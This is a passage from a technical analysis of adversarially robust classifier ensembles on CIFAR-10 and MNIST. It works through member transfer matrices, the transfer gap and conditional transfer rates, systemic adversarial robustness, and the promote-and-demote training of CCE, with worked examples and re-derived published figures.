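Margins also depend on scale. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) normalises margins before comparing networks, because multiplying a network's outputs by a constant multiplies its margin without changing its robustness. In an ensemble that averages logits, multiplying one member's logits by ten leaves that member's predictions unchanged but gives it ten times the weight. Averaging probabilities instead keeps each member's margin between −1 and 1, but an overconfident member still outweighs a less confident one. Which member prevails in S10 or S01 therefore depends partly on calibration.

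### When both members are wrong

With three or more classes, the ensemble can be right at some points in S00, even though both members are wrong there. For example, let class 1 again be the true class, and let the members give (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Member 1 predicts class 2 and member 2 predicts class 3, but the average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the ensemble correctly predicts class 1. Both members have a margin of −0.1, and the ensemble has a margin of +0.1.

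S00 is therefore not always inside the ensemble's insecure set, although Bui and colleagues describe it as a subset. They base this on their measurements, in which the share of images in S00 was below the ensemble's error rate for every method. But a smaller set need not lie inside a larger one, and they had noted earlier in the paper that the two wrong predictions need not be the same class. Subtracting the share in S00 from the ensemble's error rate gives the share of images on which only one member was fooled but the ensemble was still wrong, provided that the averaged prediction was wrong on every image in S00.

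The inclusion does hold where both members predict the same wrong class j. Each member then has f_j(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other class k, including y. Averaging these inequalities over the two members, as in the lemma, shows that the ensemble also predicts j.

The ensemble is wrong whenever both members give some class j a higher probability than the true class, even if neither predicts j. Suppose the true class is 1 and the members output (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5). They predict classes 2 and 4, but their average is (0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.25), so the ensemble predicts class 3. With only two classes, members that are both wrong must predict the same class, so S00 always lies in the ensemble's insecure set.

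Averaging affects correct and incorrect outputs differently because the regions they form have different shapes. The outputs that rank the true class first form a convex region, so the average of any two of them also ranks the true class first. The outputs that rank another class first form several convex regions, one per wrong class, and the average of two outputs from different regions can rank the true class first.

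Such rescues require both wrong members to give their chosen classes less than 75%. A wrong member gives the true class at most 50%. If one of the two gives its chosen class 75% or more, it gives the true class at most 25%, so their probabilities for the true class add up to at most 75%, which cannot beat the total for that wrong class. PGD lowers the probability of the true class as far as it can, so rescues are probably rare among the points it finds. Recording the members' predicted classes, and not only whether they were right, would allow a direct check.

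Two fooled networks can predict different wrong classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) studies examples that push one network to a chosen class, and distinguishes the case where a second network predicts neither that class nor the true one. On ImageNet, the second network is far less likely to predict the chosen class than to make some mistake. Such disagreement may be less common on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes.

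Jonas and Evans prove the same-class result in its contrapositive form. They consider an ensemble that accepts a class only if all members predict it and otherwise rejects the input, so an attacker has to make every member predict the same wrong class. They prove that if the average is right everywhere in the ball, no point in the ball makes all members agree on a wrong class. For every wrong class, some member must rank the true class above it, but it can be a different member each time, so there may be points where no member is right. In the three-class example, member 2 ranks the true class above class 2, and member 1 ranks it above class 3. The converse of the theorem is false, because with outputs (0.55, 0.45) and (0.10, 0.90) the average is wrong but the members disagree.

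### More members, and voting

With N members, each point is labelled with N binary digits that show which members are right, which gives 2^N subsets (eight for three members, 32 for five). The lemma still holds, since we can add N inequalities instead of two. An average is guaranteed to be right only in the subset where all members are right, and guaranteed to be wrong where they all choose the same wrong class. Elsewhere, the result depends on the members' probabilities.

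A vote depends much less on confidence. For three members the two rules compare as follows.

| Members that are right | Average of probabilities | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | right |
| 2 | depends on confidence | right |
| 1 | depends on confidence | wrong if the other two agree, otherwise a three-way tie |
| 0 | wrong if all choose the same class, otherwise depends on confidence | wrong |

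When every member is wrong, the true class gets no votes, so the all-wrong subset lies in the insecure set of a voting ensemble. With more members, wrong votes can also split. If two of five members are right and the other three each choose a different wrong class, the true class wins with two votes. Under the stricter majority rule of Jonas and Evans, which requires more than half of the votes, the ensemble would reject that input.

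For three voting members, the counterpart of the lemma is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(\text{vote})\subseteq\bigcup_{i<j}\big(\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(f^i)\cap\mathcal{B}_{\text{insecure}}(f^j)\big).$$

If no two members' insecure sets overlap, the vote is right everywhere in the ball, however confident the wrong member is. An average can still be wrong, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example, where one fooled member outweighed two correct ones at 60%. Voting is therefore better in principle, but a defender still has to test the vote with an attack that does not rely on its gradient.

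Making the all-wrong subset small is a poor goal for a majority vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed every way in which three classifiers could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs. In one arrangement, each input has at least one correct classifier and the errors are slightly negatively correlated, yet the vote is right on only 17 inputs, fewer than any single classifier. In the worst arrangement, all three are right on 12 inputs and exactly one is right on each of the other 18, so the vote scores 40% even though the all-wrong subset is empty. In the best, exactly two are right on 27 inputs and none on the other three, so the vote scores 90% even though the all-wrong subset holds 10% of the inputs. The share of inputs on which any given pair fails together is a better guide, at 20% in the worst arrangement and 10% in the best. Kuncheva and Whitaker studied ordinary inputs, but the same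 arithmetic applies to attacked ones.

Hsu and colleagues analyze the vote using probability. If members err independently on attacked inputs, each less than half the time, the chance that at least half of them are wrong falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. With a 30% error rate, that chance is 21.6% for three members and 7.8% for eleven. These figures describe one attacked point per image, but an attacker who knows all the members can search the rest of the ball and needs only one point where enough of them are wrong at once.

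### Why nobody can list the sets

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With a budget of 8/255, each can take up to 17 whole-number values, so a ball can contain about 10^3780 different images. Some methods are faster than checking every image, but they don't scale either. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, show that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. They therefore also offer a randomised estimate with a provable bound on its error. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes an exact procedure that keeps splitting the input space until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but concludes that under standard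 assumptions no efficient procedure can return the exact safe regions of a large network.

Proving that an insecure set is empty is more feasible. Jonas and Evans did this on MNIST with a method that sometimes fails to certify a robust image. They certified 72.7% of test images for a single network, 78.1% for a two-member averaging ensemble and 85.6% for a ten-member one. They had trained the members to resist different attacks. One network, for example, was trained to protect only even digits. On its own, it was certifiably robust on 38.0% of all test images.

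Certifying each member separately gives only a lower bound on the ensemble's robustness. Under the unanimity rule, the ensemble is secure if any member has an empty insecure set. It is also secure if two members have non-empty insecure sets that are disjoint, but separate checks cannot detect this. Jonas and Evans found separate checks fairly useful for unanimity and almost useless for majority voting with many members.

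Most evaluations use attacks instead, and an attack returns only one point per ball. Bui and colleagues report the size of S00 as the percentage of test images whose attacked version fell into it, although they refer to volume in their theoretical discussion. This percentage, like robust accuracy, depends on the attack. In the linear example, the same image counts towards S01 after an attack on model 1, S10 after an attack on model 2 and S00 after the joint step.

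The volume of the insecure set would be a poor measure of security even if one could compute it. For example, if a linear model has 3,072 weights of 1 and a clean score of 320ε, a sign step can lower the score by 3,072ε, so an attacker needs only about a tenth of the budget to fool the model. A random point in the ball typically changes the score by about 32ε, and the chance that it fools the model is below 1 in 10^21. PGD therefore finds the insecure set immediately, even though the set occupies a tiny fraction of the ball's volume.

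The same problem limits the gradient diversity rating, a proxy proposed in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). It uses the members' gradients at the clean image to estimate the fraction of directions that lower every member's confidence at once. For two members, this is half of all directions if the gradients align, a quarter if they are orthogonal and none if they are opposite. The paper only hypothesizes that the rating tracks the size of the region that fools all members. A rating of zero rules out a very small step that harms every member, but a rating of a quarter or even a thousandth leaves plenty of directions for an attacker who can compute the gradients and choose one.

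## Measuring transfer between members

The secure and insecure sets are too large to list, so a builder runs attacks and records which members each attacked image fools. The result depends on the attack, the members and how the builder summarises the records. For example, Bui and colleagues use a measure called the transfer gap, and the least robust ensemble they compared had the least transfer by that measure.

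### Filling the matrix

For an ensemble of N members, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the clean test images through every member and keep those that all members classify correctly.
2. Attack each kept image on member 1 alone, within the budget, and save the final image whether or not the attack succeeded. Do the same for every other member.
3. Run all the saved images through all the members and record the class that each one predicts.
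4. In row i and column j of an N-by-N matrix, enter a(i,j), the accuracy of member j on the images made against member i. The diagonal holds accuracy under direct attack, and the other entries hold accuracy under transferred attack.
5. Attack the combined output of the ensemble. Record the ensemble's accuracy on these images, a(en,en), and each member's prediction.
6. For each image from step 5, note which members are right. With two members, this sorts the images into S11, S10, S01 and S00.

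This takes only N + 1 rounds of attack, because testing a saved image on another member requires no new attack.

Without step 1, an image that a member already misclassifies would count as a transferred attack. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) applies the filter to each pair of networks separately. Filtering on all members at once is simpler, but it leaves fewer and easier images as the ensemble grows. Bui and colleagues ran PGD on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Their two-member ensembles had a clean accuracy of about 76%, so many of the images in their S00 were probably misclassified before any attack.

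The finished matrix also allows a check for gradient masking, since the diagonal entry should be the lowest in each column.

### Choosing the attack

A weak attack can fail even on the source network. Ravikumar and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 on undefended VGG11 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, and PGD fooled the source on about 3,290 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small ℓ2 change just large enough to fool the network, succeeded on about 8,280. Its largest pixel change per image averaged 0.027, below PGD's limit of 0.031, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples within that limit.

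An attack can also fool its source network and still be a poor test of transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-18, another common architecture, from different random weights and tested transfer across all 90 ordered pairs. Each attack fooled the source on nearly all of the roughly 9,085 images that both networks classified correctly, but the share that also fooled the second network varied widely.

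| Attack on the source | Share that also fooled the target | Average ℓ2 size of the change | Average largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 1.41 | 0.031 |
| Carlini–Wagner, no extra confidence | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 82.9% | 0.99 | 0.086 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 0.008 |

DeepFool and the plain Carlini–Wagner attack stop just across the source's decision boundary. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so the change often does not cross it. When Ravikumar and colleagues required the source to misclassify with high confidence, the Carlini–Wagner examples transferred well, but the largest pixel change rose to nearly three times the PGD budget. PGD run for many steps is therefore a better choice for testing members under an ℓ∞ budget, because it keeps raising the loss after the source misclassifies the example.

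Measured transfer also depends on the attack budget. Bui and colleagues attacked an ensemble trained with ADP, which makes members spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes, and tested the examples on an ensemble trained with their own method, CCE. At 8/255, the ADP ensemble's accuracy on these examples was 42.9% and the CCE ensemble's was 59.9%. At 12/255, the accuracies were 24.9% and 47.1%, so the difference grew from 17.0 to 22.2 points. Ravikumar and colleagues consider one attack strength sufficient in most cases because transfer rises steadily with strength, but two pairs of networks can both show a steady rise and still change rank as strength increases. Measuring at the training budget, one smaller budget and one larger budget is safer.

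An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims at a chosen one. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced ADP in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* and reported transfer matrices for both kinds of attack on three-member CIFAR-10 ensembles. For untargeted attacks, each entry is the target member's accuracy, so lower values mean more transfer. For targeted attacks, each entry is how often the target member predicts the chosen class, so higher values mean more transfer. By both measures, attacks transferred less between members trained with ADP than between members trained separately.

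The targeted count matters because an averaging ensemble is certain to fail when all members choose the same wrong class. Targeted attacks can also be stronger than untargeted ones. Bui and colleagues ran a separate 20-step attack towards each class and counted an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeded. A two-member ADP ensemble had 27.8% accuracy on this test, compared with 42.2% under 100 steps of untargeted PGD.

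The attack on the whole ensemble has a difficulty of its own, which Ravikumar and colleagues call gradient domination. Suppose that, at one pixel, the loss gradients of three members are 10, −1 and −1. Their average is positive, so PGD raises the pixel value, which helps the attack on the first member and hinders it on the other two. Ravikumar and colleagues instead let each member contribute only the sign of its gradient:

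$$D=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\Big).$$

In the example, this lowers the pixel value. On ensembles that were not adversarially trained, the change made the attack up to 1.56 times as successful. The advantage was clearest at small budgets and had mostly disappeared by about 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. A builder who works with smaller budgets should run both versions and keep the stronger result for each image.

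### The transfer gap and the conditional transfer rate

For two members, Bui and colleagues define the transfer gap as

$$T = a^{(1,2)}-a^{(1,1)}+a^{(2,1)}-a^{(2,2)},$$

which is the sum of the two transferred accuracies minus the sum of the two direct ones. With accuracies in percent, T is at most 200. A small T is meant to show that attacks transfer well, since an attack then does nearly as much harm to the other member as to its source. With more than two members, one can average a(i,j) − a(i,i) over all ordered pairs, so that the value does not grow with N.

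The conditional transfer rate leaves out the attacks that failed on their source. Writing xⁱ for the image made from x against member i, it is

$$C(i\to j)=\frac{\#\{x: f_i(x^i)\neq y \text{ and } f_j(x^i)\neq y\}}{\#\{x: f_i(x^i)\neq y\}}.$$

Ravikumar and colleagues use this ratio, and the percentages in the table above are values of it.

As an invented example, suppose an attack on member 1 fools it on 80 of 100 images. Of these 80 attacked images, 40 also fool member 2. Another 5 fool member 2 but not member 1. Then a(1,1) is 20%, a(1,2) is 55%, and C(1→2) is 50%. The difference between the two accuracies, 35 points, equals the 40 images that fooled only member 1 minus the 5 that fooled only member 2. In general, with rates written as fractions,

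$$a^{(i,j)}-a^{(i,i)}=\big(1-a^{(i,i)}\big)\big(1-C(i\to j)\big)-\Pr(\text{only } j \text{ is fooled}).$$

The last term is usually small for a strong attack on member i, so the gap T is roughly the source's failure rate times the share of its failures that do not transfer. If half of the successful attacks transfer, T is 35 points when the source keeps 30% accuracy under direct attack and 20 points when it keeps 60%. A more robust source therefore makes T smaller even though the conditional rate is the same. If no attack succeeds, T is zero, as it is for two identical networks.

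The conditional rate has the opposite weakness. It does not account for how often the attack on the source succeeds. If an attack fools its source on 5% of images and 90% of those transfer, it fools both members on only 4.5% of images. If it always fools its source and 30% transfer, it fools both on 30%. The rate is also unreliable when it is based on few successes, and undefined when there are none.

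In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested eight networks that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled. They define transferability as one minus the target's accuracy, whether or not the examples fooled the source. After printing and scanning, none of the 500 examples made against one network at the standard budget fooled that network. In the transfer test, however, 0.6% of the examples made against it fooled a second network, which had withstood all the query-based attacks aimed at it. That is about three examples if the transfer test also used 500. If the budgets matched, the transfer rate among examples that fooled the source would be undefined for this pair, even though the second network did fail. With so few failures, the raw counts are more informative than any ratio.

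Both measures depend heavily on the attack. For the ResNet-18 pairs, direct accuracy on the filtered images was close to zero under both PGD and the plain Carlini–Wagner attack, so the conditional rates of 89.9% and 3.9% correspond to T values of about 20 and 192. A value of either measure is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, the number of steps, the budget and the filter.

Transfer can also differ by direction. When Ravikumar and colleagues used the high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack, 88% of the examples made on ResNet-18 networks trained with plain gradient descent fooled networks trained with Adam, but only 15% of examples transferred the other way. With PGD, the rates were 92% and 95%. Averaging the two directions would hide the difference found with Carlini–Wagner, and measuring only one direction could miss it.

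### The figures for ADP and CCE

Bui and colleagues compared two-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. CCE trains each member on its own adversarial examples and also promotes or demotes it on the other member's. They also tested CCE without the promoting and demoting terms. The third ensemble combined ADP with adversarial training, so all three had some protection. The table gives percentages, and the rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures.

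| | ADP | CCE without crossing terms | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 under direct attack, a(1,1) | 31.0 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| Member 2 under direct attack, a(2,2) | 33.1 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| Mean accuracy under transferred attack* | 61.7 | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| Transfer gap T | 59.3 | 36.1 | 33.7 |
| Both members right, S11 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 39.9 |
| Exactly one right, S10 + S01* | 24.8 | 13.7 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong, S00 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
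| Ensemble under ensemble attack, a(en,en) | 42.9 | 43.3 | 45.5 |

T is 25.6 points larger for ADP than for CCE, mostly because ADP's members are less resistant to direct attack. For ADP, the direct accuracies add up to 64.1, so the transferred accuracies must add up to 59.3 + 64.1 = 123.4, a mean of 61.7. For CCE, the direct accuracies add up to 83.1 and the transferred ones to 116.8, a mean of 58.4. ADP's lower direct accuracies therefore account for 19.0 of the 25.6 points, and its higher transferred accuracies for only 6.6. A large T is not enough to show that attacks transfer poorly between members, because T also increases when the members are weaker against direct attack.

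T was 2.4 points lower in the version of CCE with the crossing terms than in the version without them, almost entirely because its members were slightly harder to attack directly. Transferred accuracy hardly changed, so little of the drop in T reflects more transfer.

ADP's members seem to share a smaller proportion of their successful attacks than CCE's. The published accuracies give only an upper limit on the conditional rate C(i→j), which cannot exceed the target's error rate divided by the source's. On unfiltered images, the limit calculated from the mean error rates is about 56% for ADP (38.3/68.0) and 71% for CCE (41.6/58.5). If we assume that both members misclassified the same 24% of images before the attack, excluding those images lowers the limits to about 33% and 51%. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that adversarial training makes a member harder to fool but makes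 its remaining errors more like those of the other members.

Bui and colleagues also measured transfer between networks that had no common training. They made adversarial examples on one whole ensemble and tried them on another, trained separately by a different method. Accuracy under these attacks ranged from 57.4% to 61.8% between the ADP, CCE and ordinary adversarially trained ensembles. The accuracies for transfer between members of the same ensemble, 61.7% and 58.4%, fall within that range. The comparison is rough, because it sets whole ensembles against single members, but it gives little sign that either method made its members unusually different from each other.

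### Which attack the four subsets describe

The four subset shares come from the attack on the ensemble, not from the direct attacks on its members. If they came from the attack on member 1, S11 and S10 would add up to that member's direct accuracy, a(1,1). For ADP, they add up to 37.4%, but a(1,1) is 31.0%. The shares do not fit a pool of the examples made against each member either, because the members' average accuracy would then be about 47%, and the shares imply 38%. They do fit an attack on the combined output, which lowers each member's accuracy somewhat less than a direct attack does and more than a transferred one.

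Bui and colleagues derive two more figures from these shares:

$$nT = 100\%-a^{(en,en)}-|S_{00}|,\qquad a_{\text{single}}=a^{(en,en)}-|S_{11}|.$$

The figure nT is meant to be the share of images on which one member is right but the ensemble is wrong, and a_single the share on which the ensemble is right and only one member is. For ADP, nT is 7.6% and a_single is 17.2%; for CCE, they are 5.0% and 5.6%. If the ensemble correctly classifies a share r of the images in S00, the true figures are nT + r and a_single − r. Either way, the two add up to S10 + S01, apart from rounding.

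S00 is 49.5% for both methods, so the attack on the ensemble fooled both members together just as often under CCE as under ADP, though not necessarily on the same images. Since the ensemble's accuracy is 100% minus S00 minus nT, CCE's advantage of 2.6 points (45.5% against 42.9%) is the difference in nT, the share of images where only one member was right and the averaged prediction was wrong. CCE's nT is lower because there were fewer images where only one member was right. The averaged prediction was right on about half of those images with CCE (5.6 of 10.7 points), compared with more than two thirds with ADP (17.2 of 24.8).

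Bui and colleagues point out that most successful attacks on the CCE ensemble have to fool both members. The share is 91% for CCE (49.5 of 54.5) and 87% for ADP. The methods differ far more on the images that the ensemble still classifies correctly under attack. Both members are right on 88% of those images for CCE and 60% for ADP, so ADP depends more on one member outweighing the other.

The sampling error of an accuracy near 45% on 10,000 images is about half a point, so the choice of test images can hardly explain a difference of 2.6 points. But Bui and colleagues give one figure for each method, and retraining the same ensemble from new random weights could change the result by an unknown amount.

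### Whether members must resist direct attacks

From these results, Bui and colleagues hypothesized that a secure ensemble needs members that each resist direct attack. Their four ensembles support this, since ensemble accuracy rose as T fell. Ordinary adversarial training on the combined output gave the largest T, 65.5, and the lowest accuracy, 40.7%, followed in order by ADP, CCE without crossing terms, and CCE.

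The sizes of the differences support the conclusion less well. Going from ADP to CCE without crossing terms raised the members' mean direct accuracy by 8.4 points but the ensemble's accuracy by only 0.4. Adding the crossing terms raised direct accuracy by another 1.2 points and the ensemble's by 2.2. If direct robustness were the main cause, the first change should have produced most of the ensemble's gain.

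Under stronger attacks, the results were different. With a separate attack towards each class, the accuracy of the two-member ensemble was 27.8% for ADP, 31.1% for CCE without crossing terms and 31.9% for CCE. Most of the gain now came with the step from ADP to CCE without crossing terms, which made the members more robust. AutoAttack, run on 1,000 images, gave the same pattern, with accuracies of 24.4%, 29.2% and 29.9%. Twenty steps of untargeted PGD probably overstated the ADP ensemble's robustness, and the stronger tests are better evidence for the hypothesis than the figures Bui and colleagues based it on.

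Even so, robust members helped in only a few ensembles of small networks, which doesn't show that every ensemble needs them. In theory, weak members can still make a secure average if they fail in separate parts of the ball. This is harder with only two members, because a direct attack makes one as wrong as it can and the other must outweigh it alone. With four or five members, several can outweigh the one under attack, which may be why the four-member ensemble of Grefenstette and colleagues did better than its best member. ADP also gained more than CCE from combining its members. Its ensemble's accuracy was 9.8 points above its better member's direct accuracy, compared with 3.8 points for CCE. Ideally, members should both resist direct attacks and fail in separate parts of the ball, but a builder who must choose for a two-member ensemble should start with members that resist direct attacks.

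### Choosing members by transfer

Ravikumar and colleagues used the conditional rate to select ensemble members from a set of already trained networks. They measured it for every pair in both directions, averaged the two values and chose the networks with the lowest averages. Each ensemble's output was the majority vote of its members, or the output of a randomly chosen member when there was no majority.

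One selected ensemble consisted of three ResNet-18 networks. One received ordinary images, one received images reduced to one bit per colour value, and one received images reduced to two bits. At a budget of 0.01, the ensemble was 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network, 1.36 times as robust as the two-bit network and 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary one. The one-bit and two-bit networks therefore each had most of the ensemble's robustness on their own.

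These networks had no adversarial training, and the budget was about a third of the usual one. Rounding the input also blocks the gradient. Ravikumar and colleagues attacked with an approximate gradient instead, but some of the apparent robustness may come from errors in the approximation. Their claim that transfer between members determines an ensemble's robustness is therefore hard to separate from the effect that Bui and colleagues stress. For adversarially trained members, it would be sensible to set a minimum direct accuracy first and then select for low conditional rates.

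### Measures based on gradients or on chance

The gradient diversity rating avoids choosing an attack altogether. For two members whose gradients meet at an angle θ, measured in radians, the share of directions that lower both members' confidence is

$$R=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

and the rating is the average of R over the test images. For N members with roughly orthogonal gradients, one expects about 1/2^N, or 12.5% for three members. That is the natural baseline, because separately trained networks tend to have gradients close to orthogonal. For five or more members, there is no simple formula, but one can draw random directions and count how many lower every member's confidence.

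*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the rating, gives two counterexamples to it. In the first, three copies of one adversarially trained network have a rating of 50%, compared with about 12.5% for three ordinary networks trained separately, yet the copies may well resist attack better. In the second, the ensemble has one member for each class, and each member always predicts its own class. All gradients are then zero and the rating is perfect, but the ensemble is useless.

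On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), attacks tended to succeed less often against three-member ensembles with lower ratings. An attack counted as successful only if all three members predicted the same wrong class. The trend was noisy for the two iterative attacks, which were tested on only 500 images. At larger budgets, PGD succeeded so often that the rating made little difference.

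*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* also proposes a collaboration rating, which does depend on an attack. It divides the share of images on which all members give the same wrong class by the product of the members' individual failure rates. The ratio is near 1 if members fail independently but give the same wrong class when they fail together, and it rises as their failures overlap more. If an attack fools each of two members on half of the images and both give the same wrong class on 40% of all images, the ratio is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6.

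We can calculate something similar from Bui and colleagues' figures by dividing S00 by the product of the two direct error rates, which gives 1.07 for ADP and 1.45 for CCE. The match is rough because the figures come from different attacks, count all wrong classes, and include images misclassified before the attack. The ratio also has the same fault as T. When an attack always fools both members, the ratio cannot exceed 1, even if the members are identical. The failures of weak members cannot overlap much more than chance would predict, so weak members look diverse.

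### Counting how many inputs an attacker needs

A pairwise transfer matrix cannot show whether one input fools three members at once. Suppose one input fools only members A and B, a second fools only B and C, and a third fools only A and C. Attacks transfer within every pair, but none of these inputs fools all three members. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure overlap across any number of models by finding the fewest inputs needed to fool a given share of the models. They designed the measure for separately deployed models, but it can also be applied to the members of an ensemble.

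Let C(x′) be the set of models that the input x′ fools, and M the number of models. For an image x, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac1M\,\min\Big\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V}C(x')\Big|\ge(1-\delta)M\Big\},$$

where V is a set of inputs within the budget around x, and δ is the share of models that may escape. If no set of inputs fools enough models, SAR is defined as 1. A low value means that a few inputs are enough.

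Finding the smallest set exactly is a version of the set cover problem, for which no efficient exact method is known. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure:

1. Attack all the models together. For image networks, the attack is PGD on their average loss.
2. If the resulting input fools at least one model, keep it and remove every model that it fools.
3. If it fools none, attack one remaining model by itself. If that works, keep the input and remove all the models it fools. If not, set the model aside as one that the attack cannot fool.
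4. Repeat with the remaining models until the required share has been fooled or no models are left.
5. Divide the number of inputs kept by M, or return 1 if the procedure fell short of the required share.

The procedure can use too many inputs because the attack may miss an input that fools more models, or because an early choice that fools many models may lead to a larger set overall. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on SAR, and a weak attack makes models look more diverse than they are. If each attack on several models fools at least a fraction α of the largest number that any single input could fool, the procedure needs at most 1 + (ln τ)/α times the minimum number of inputs, where τ is the number of models to be fooled. However, nobody can observe α, and the guarantee is of little use for small ensembles. For four models and a perfect attack (α = 1), the factor is 2.39, so if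 the minimum is two inputs, the guarantee still allows an estimate of four, which is the maximum possible.

For their MNIST experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three pools of 20 networks. Networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third also differed in architecture. They counted a network as fooled when its prediction differed from the one it gave on the clean image. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, SAR was substantially higher in the pool with mixed architectures than in the other two, and it stayed higher at larger budgets.

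Part of that difference may come from individual robustness. SAR is 1 when too few networks can be fooled, so a pool of robust but very similar networks would also score highly at a small budget. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoided most of this problem in a second experiment, in which they trained the 20 networks of the mixed pool further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the networks fell considerably, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks hardly changed. Networks can therefore come to share more weaknesses without becoming individually weaker, and measuring only their accuracy under direct attack would not show this.

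The next table shows what the measure adds, using an ensemble of four members, A, B, C and D. In every row, an attacker can fool each member with some input, so individual robustness is the same. The rows differ in which members a single input can fool at the same time.

| Largest groups that one input can fool | Inputs to fool two members | Inputs to fool three | Inputs to fool all four |
|---|---|---|---|
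| A, B, C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C; D alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B; C and D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each member alone | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Dividing each number by four gives SAR. The greedy procedure can miss the minimum even in a case this small. Suppose that, in the third row, another input fools both B and C. If the first attack finds that input, A and D remain, and no single input fools both. The procedure then needs three inputs and gives 0.75, although two are enough and the true value is 0.5.

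The members of an ensemble all receive the same input, so an attacker cannot combine the effects of several inputs. An attack succeeds only if one input fools enough members to change the combined answer. In the first two rows, one input can fool three members, and if they agree on the wrong class, a majority vote fails. In the third row, one input can split the vote two against two. If the ensemble averages probabilities, fooling two members, or even one, may be enough if they are sufficiently confident. Two ensembles can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker defeats them even when fooling all four members takes two inputs in both, as in the second and third rows.

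## Training with promoting and demoting

Bui and colleagues designed CCE around the four subsets. During training, attacked images should move from S00, where both members are wrong, to S10 or S01, and then to S11, where both are right. To achieve this, each member trains on its own adversarial examples and those of the other members. What it learns from another member's example depends on whether it already classifies that example correctly.

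### One training step

With two members, a training step runs as follows:

1. Run PGD on member 1 alone to turn each image x into x¹, and on member 2 alone to turn it into x².
2. Train both members on the clean images with their true labels.
3. Train member 1 on x¹ and member 2 on x², also with the true labels. This is ordinary adversarial training.
4. Pass x¹ to member 2 and x² to member 1.
5. If member 2 classifies x¹ correctly, promote it, which means training it on x¹ with the true label so that it stays right. If it misclassifies x¹, demote it by training it to spread its probability evenly over all classes. Treat member 1 and x² in the same way.
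6. Add up each member's terms and update its weights.

A strong attack on member 1 leaves x¹ in S01 or S00. If x¹ is in S01, both members train towards the true class, which should move it to S11. If it is in S00, member 1 trains towards the true class and member 2 towards uncertainty, which should move it to S10.

Demoting limits the harm that a wrong member does to the average, and it also gives the members opposite tasks on the same image. Bui and colleagues expect these opposite tasks to make the members' errors negatively correlated, which helps ordinary ensembles.

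Suppose there are ten classes, and training has led member 1 to assign x¹ a probability of 0.40 for the true class and 0.35 for a rival class. The ensemble's prediction then depends on member 2.

| Member 2's output on x¹ | Average for the true class | Average for the rival | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class 0.10, rival 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.475 | wrong |
| Uniform, 0.10 for every class | 0.25 | 0.225 | right |
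| True class 0.50, rival 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.325 | right |

Member 2's probability for the true class is 0.10 in both of the first two rows, so demoting helps only by lowering the rival's probability. Demoting also leaves the ensemble dependent on member 1, because member 2's uniform output adds the same amount to every class. If the attacker finds a nearby point where member 1 slightly prefers the rival and member 2 is still uniform, the ensemble is wrong there. Successful promoting, as in the last row, gives a margin of 0.125 instead of 0.025.

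### The loss

For N members, Bui and colleagues minimise this loss for member n:

$$\mathcal L^n = C\big(f^n(x),y\big)+C\big(f^n(x^n),y\big)+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq n}\Big[\lambda_{pm}\,w_i\,C\big(f^n(x^i),y\big)-\lambda_{dm}\,(1-w_i)\,H\big(f^n(x^i)\big)\Big].$$

C is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability for the true class. H is the entropy of the member's output, −Σ f_k ln f_k, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. The first two terms correspond to steps 2 and 3. The terms in the sum, called the crossing terms, do the promoting and demoting. Dividing by N − 1 keeps their total weight the same however many members there are.

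The factor w_i replaces the switch in step 5. A hard switch would be 1 when member n classifies xⁱ correctly and 0 when it does not. Bui and colleagues use a soft indicator, which is the probability that member n assigns to the true class of xⁱ. If that probability is 0.8, the promoting term has a weight of 0.8 and the demoting term has a weight of 0.2.

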